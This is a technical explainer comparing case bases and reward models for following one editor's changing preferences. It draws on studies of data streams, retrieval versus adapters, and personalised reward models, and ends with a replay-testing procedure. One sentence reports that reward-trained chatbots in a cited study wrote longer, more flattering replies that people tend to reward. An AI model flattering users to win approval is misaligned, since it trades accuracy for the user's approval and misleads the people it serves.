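IBLStreams also recovered in every task that involved predicting a number, such as a house price, although most of the fitted models did too. Its weakness was how far its performance dropped. When it detects an abrupt change, it deletes a share of its cases that grows with its error rate, and Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest that this sometimes left the case base almost empty. On the simulated data with five categories, its performance dropped further when the change was faster.

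The test is weaker evidence for case bases than the table suggests. It included only one case base, and on the page blocks and letters data the only competitor was a decision tree, which has to rebuild its branches after a change. A small logistic reward model refitted after every session doesn't have that problem. The inputs were tables with at most 32 columns, and the test included no neural reward models. Shaker and Hüllermeier present the results as an illustration of their method, not as proof that one design is better.

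*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) later tested neural networks too. Nearest-neighbour voting on a network's features beat a neural classifier on the same features by 20 to 30% on changing streams of images. But the classifier stayed fixed while the case base kept growing, so the result is stronger evidence for updating than for storing cases.

### Retrieval or training for one user

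Newer research on personal language models compares retrieving a user's past records for the prompt with training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on those records while the large model stays fixed.

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tested both methods on seven tasks, such as predicting a person's product ratings and writing their email subject lines. Retrieval improved scores by an average of 14.9% over no personalisation, fine-tuning an adapter improved them by 1.1%, and combining the two improved them by 16.0%. Retrieving the four latest records did about as well as retrieving the four that shared the most words with the input, with scores differing by at most 0.01 on each task's main measure.

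As the number of records grew, adapters helped more and retrieval helped less. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) also found that adapters helped more with longer histories. On a task of choosing tags for films, personal adapters raised accuracy from 36.1% to 48.8%. Adapters trained on another user's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from the user's own tastes. Users with fewer than 100 records gained 0 to 4 points on average, while the eight users with more gained an average of 17. On the other six tasks, personal adapters made little difference.

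An editor produces 100 comparisons in two and a half weeks, but an adapter for one rater could need longer than that to catch up after a reversal. The count of useful comparisons about length starts again from zero, and a choice between two drafts carries less information than a choice among 15 film tags.

Neither study measured how well the methods follow a user who changes. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) came closer by dividing the real histories of 100 researchers and 100 product reviewers into five consecutive periods. After each period, the systems wrote new abstracts or reviews, which Kim and Kim scored by word overlap with what the person actually wrote.

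| Method | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| Retrieval, current period only | 0.301 | 0.276 |
| Retrieval, whole history | 0.299 | 0.275 |
| Adapter, current period only | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| Adapter, whole history | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| SPRInG, which combines an adapter and retrieval | 0.350 | 0.326 |

Here adapters did better than retrieval, which made the reviews worse than no personalisation. Using the whole history hurt the adapters on abstracts, where their score fell from 0.319 in the first test period to 0.282 in the fourth. Either outdated records or repeated training on the same old texts could explain the decline. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise found that full retraining with equal weight on old and new data did worse than updating one adapter in sequence.

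In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two models trained on the earlier ratings to one that received a description of the user in its prompt. That description contained demographic details and, in some cases, a summary of the person's preferences, so the experiment didn't test a case base of retrieved judgements.

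Training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's, perhaps partly because the personal part of the model was two years out of date. Kirk and colleagues had no version trained on fresh ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the result came from stale ratings or a real lack of individual differences. The trained models also wrote longer and more flattering replies, which people tend to reward whatever their individual tastes.

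The comparison most like the editor's task uses simulated raters. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a user's past comparisons and asked which of two new responses the user would prefer. Models that read the comparisons in their prompt were right 51% to 60% of the time. A version of Cai and colleagues' meta-learned reward model, which fits a few weights for each user, reached 57% to 71%. Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, encodes the comparisons in a small set of personal weights and reached 61% to 75%.

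In another test, the researchers reversed the labels on the past comparisons, making every rejected response the chosen one. The models that read these comparisons in the prompt changed only 14% of the predictions they had previously got right, compared with 78% for P-TTT. A program that retrieves the editor's latest judgements could therefore put the right evidence in the prompt and still get the old recommendation. The models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may follow the labels better.

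### A change in one topic or in all of them

Which design adapts faster depends on how widely a change in preference applies. Suppose the editor's articles are split evenly among ten topics, and the editor now picks the shorter draft 80% of the time in every topic. Suppose also that repeated pairs have shown when the preference reversed, so both designs can ignore the outdated judgements.

A reward model with a single parameter for length learns from all 40 comparisons in the next session. The chance that most of them favour the shorter draft is over 99.9%, so the model almost certainly recommends shorter drafts in every topic a week after the change. A case base that votes within topics has only four new judgements per topic from that session. If it breaks ties at random, its chance of recommending the shorter draft in a given topic is 90% after one session, 97% after two and 99% after three.

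Now suppose the editor changes preference only for match reports. The case base still has a 90% chance of making the right recommendation in that topic after one session. But across all topics the editor still picks the longer draft 74% of the time, so the length model keeps recommending long match reports, and the editor would reject 80% of them. More data won't correct this, because the model has no parameter to represent the exception.

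The advantage in each case comes from what the program treats as similar, which a designer can change in either design. A case base that searches by difference in length and ignores the topic can learn a general change from one session. A reward model with a separate length parameter for each topic can learn a local one, but then needs as many judgements per topic as the case base. A compromise is to give the reward model both:

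score advantage of the longer draft = b + c(topic).

The general preference is b, and c is a correction for each topic, which a penalty keeps near zero unless the evidence is strong. Suppose the penalty is c²/2 and b stays fixed at its old value of 1.39. If the rater chooses the shorter match report three times out of four, the predicted chance of choosing the longer one falls from 80% to 55%. If the rater chooses the shorter one six times out of eight, it falls to 45%, and the recommendation switches to the shorter report.

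Some evidence suggests that people's preferences differ by topic. In *EXACT* (2026), a program used short lists of attributes to describe each person's taste in summaries. With one language model, the list from the person's most similar past question predicted 65.1% of choices correctly, compared with 57.4% for a single list per person. Two other models showed similar gains. For recommender systems, *RAIE* (2026) reports that updating one adapter for all of a user's tastes improved predictions of new choices but made the system partly forget old ones. Using separate adapters for groups of related preferences reduced this forgetting.

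### Updates, mistakes and cost

The two designs also differ in how easy they are to maintain. The noise figures below compare a vote of five equally weighted cases with a length estimate that uses a discount factor of 49/51.

| | Case base | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of update | Uses a new judgement in the next decision | Needs a refit or an incremental update |
| Data needed after a change | A few new cases in every affected topic | One session for a general change that its features can describe |
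| Noise | One odd answer can move the estimate by 20 points | The newest answer can move the estimate by about 4 points |
| Returning tastes | Can reactivate archived cases, including only some of them | Can return to a saved version, but loses everything learned since |
| Undoing a wrong update | Delete or reweight the record | Refit without the record, which is quick only for a small model |
| Tracing a decision | Lists the cases that voted | Shows feature weights if the model is simple, but not the judgements behind them |
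| Cost | Almost nothing to update, but a search for each decision | Training for each refit, but little work for each decision |

In *Efficient Instance-Based Learning on Data Streams* (2007), Beringer and Hüllermeier wrote that the choice between the two designs depends on whether new examples or new questions arrive faster. They ruled out PECS, which deactivates cases without deleting them, because an endless stream would fill the memory. Neither arrival rates nor memory limits matter much for one editor's small archive.

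The time and energy used for training can matter if the reward model is a language model. Geyko and colleagues trained an adapter on 405 product reviews on an iPhone 17 Pro, which took an hour and three quarters and used 47% of the battery. Training time grew in proportion to the amount of text. At the same rate per example, training on a year of the editor's comparisons would take about nine hours, and training on the latest 80 would take about 20 minutes. Both estimates are too low if a pair of drafts is longer than a review and its retrieved examples. Restricting training to recent judgements therefore saves time as well as reducing staleness.

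In a neural network, as Shaker and Hüllermeier point out, a program can't simply cancel the effect of one example on the weights and can at best reduce it gradually. P-TTT seems to be an exception, because it adds each comparison to the personal weights separately:

new weights = old weights + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The vector v points in the direction of higher reward, and η is the step size. After many comparisons, the total change is the sum of these terms. A program that stored the terms could subtract the term for a mistaken judgement, or multiply each term by γ for every step of age, without retraining the network.

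The same formula connects the two designs. If dᵢ is the difference k⁺ − k⁻ for an old comparison and q is the corresponding difference between two new drafts, the old comparisons change the new score gap by an amount proportional to

Σ dᵢ · q.

Each old comparison thus adds a vote weighted by its similarity to the new one, much as in the in-context method of Sun and colleagues. The program could list the comparisons with the largest votes as evidence for its decision. Wang and colleagues prove that the decision depends on a sum of these votes, but only for a network with one layer of personal weights. They leave changing preferences to future work, so discounting the votes by age remains untested.

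The list of retrieved cases is a less reliable explanation of a prediction when a language model reads the cases to make it. The test with reversed labels showed that a model can use the content of past comparisons while largely ignoring which response the user chose.

### Combining a model with recent cases

Combining the two designs has generally worked better than using either alone. Geyko and colleagues also found that, on all seven of their tasks, an adapter trained on other people's records worked best with four of the user's own records in the prompt.

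The simplest combination for a rater keeps a slowly changing reward model and uses recent cases to correct its errors. For a new pair of drafts, the program does the following:

1. It asks the reward model for the probability that the editor will pick the longer draft.
2. It retrieves recent comparisons similar to the new pair.
3. For each one, it subtracts the model's prediction from the answer, which is 1 for the longer draft and 0 for the shorter.
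4. It adds a cautious average of these errors to the model's prediction.

In symbols,

p = p(model) + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / (m + Σ wᵢ).

The weight wᵢ reflects similarity and age, yᵢ is the editor's answer, and pᵢ is the model's prediction for that comparison. A larger m makes the correction smaller. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance that the editor will pick the longer draft, m is 4, and the program finds eight similar recent comparisons of equal weight. If the editor picked the longer draft in two of them, the average error is −0.55 and the corrected probability is 43%, so the program recommends the shorter draft before anyone refits the model.

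With no similar cases, the correction is zero and the program relies on the model. If the editor's preference hasn't changed, eight cases will wrongly reverse the recommendation about one time in 800. If the preference has completely reversed, eight cases will correct the recommendation 80% of the time. The program should recalculate the pᵢ after every refit, or it will count the same change twice.

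Kim and Kim's SPRInG divides the work in a similar way. After each period, it trains the adapter on the 30% of new records with the highest "drift score", which is high when the adapter predicts a record less accurately than the original model does. It then stores up to 50 records that the updated adapter still predicts badly. To write a new text, it averages the adapted model's word probabilities with and without retrieved records, and skips retrieval when no stored record is similar enough.

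On abstracts, the adapter alone scored 0.324, the version with retrieved records alone scored 0.294, and the averaged version scored 0.350. Choosing the training records by drift score also helped, since an adapter trained on all the new records scored only 0.300.

That selection rule would be dangerous for a noisy rater. An editor who steadily prefers the longer draft 80% of the time will pick the shorter one about eight times in a session of 40. If the program trains only on the 12 answers it predicted worst, those eight will be among them, and two thirds of the training data will favour the shorter draft. Kim and Kim's score includes a term that filters out badly formed text, but it would not catch an odd choice between two well-formed drafts. A personal system should train on all recent comparisons, or first confirm the surprising ones by showing the rater those pairs again.

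Kim and Kim also simulated a taste that goes away and comes back. For 20 users, they replaced the third and fourth periods with another person's history, then returned to the original person's. In the final period, SPRInG scored 0.346, compared with 0.349 without the interruption. This is encouraging, but the test had no version that kept using the wrong person's history, so it doesn't show how much a failure to adapt would have affected the score.

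Another combination shares most of the model between raters and gives each rater a small personal layer, similar to the short list of weights in Cai and colleagues' design. In the personalised model of Kirk and colleagues, each rater's weights mix shared components into ten vectors that the program places before the prompt. During training, part of the loss uses a generic layer instead of the personal one, so the model also has a reasonable starting point for new raters. After the editor's reversal, a program could keep the shared components fixed and refit only the editor's weights on discounted comparisons, which should need far less data than refitting the whole network. This works only if the shared components can represent the editor's new preference. For example, a model trained on people who all like long drafts may have no component for brevity.

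### A replay test for one rater

Since none of these results settles which design suits a particular rater, the best evidence is that rater's own archive. A replay test runs both designs through the archive in order and checks how well each would have predicted the next session:

1. Sort the comparisons by session. Use the first ten sessions to start both designs, the next ten to choose their settings, and the rest to score them.
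2. Give both designs the same information about each pair, such as embeddings, lengths and the edition. Try the same number of settings for each, including a discount factor of 1.
3. Before each session, fit the reward model and fill the case base with judgements from earlier sessions only.
4. Record both predictions for every comparison in the session, then add the answers to both designs. If one design updates after each answer, let the other do so too.
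5. Once the settings are final, run the scored sessions once. Changing the settings after seeing the results would turn the test into more tuning.

A random split of the archive would spoil the test, because the programs could learn from session 15 before predicting session 12. Kim and Kim avoid this by holding out the latest 10% of each period.

The fairest score comes from new pairs that the program chose at random. Repeated pairs need a separate score because a case base can look up the earlier answer to exactly the same question, which it can't do with new drafts. Pairs that one design selected because it was uncertain are unfair to that design, since they are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

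Accuracy is a sufficient test if the program only picks drafts. If it also uses probabilities, for example to decide when to ask the editor, the test should include the logarithmic penalty used to train the reward model. A unanimous vote of five would give a probability of 100%, and the penalty would be infinite if the vote were wrong. Adding one imaginary vote for each draft lowers the probability to 6/7, or 86%. The rater's flip rate on repeated pairs shows the highest accuracy possible. If a rater flips 32% of the time and the pairs are equally noisy, the rater gives their usual answer 80% of the time, so no design can exceed 80% accuracy on those pairs in the long run.

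If the archive contains no clear change, the reader can use Shaker and Hüllermeier's method to create one. They can choose a date within a stretch of sessions that shows no sign of drift, then make two copies of the stretch. In one copy, they can reverse every later answer where the drafts differ mainly in length, which tests a general change. In the other, they can reverse only the later answers about match reports, which tests a local change. Both copies keep the rater's real noise. A third copy, with the relevant answers reversed from the beginning, shows the level each design should return to. A design's recovery time is the number of sessions it takes to reach 95% of that level. The invented changes used for scoring should have different dates from any used for tuning.

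Only the comparisons on which the two designs disagree can show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 20% of pairs. If one design is more accurate by 10 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level takes about 155 comparisons in total, or four weeks of scored sessions. A difference of 4 points takes about 980 comparisons, or almost six months, and the editor's preferences may change again in that time.
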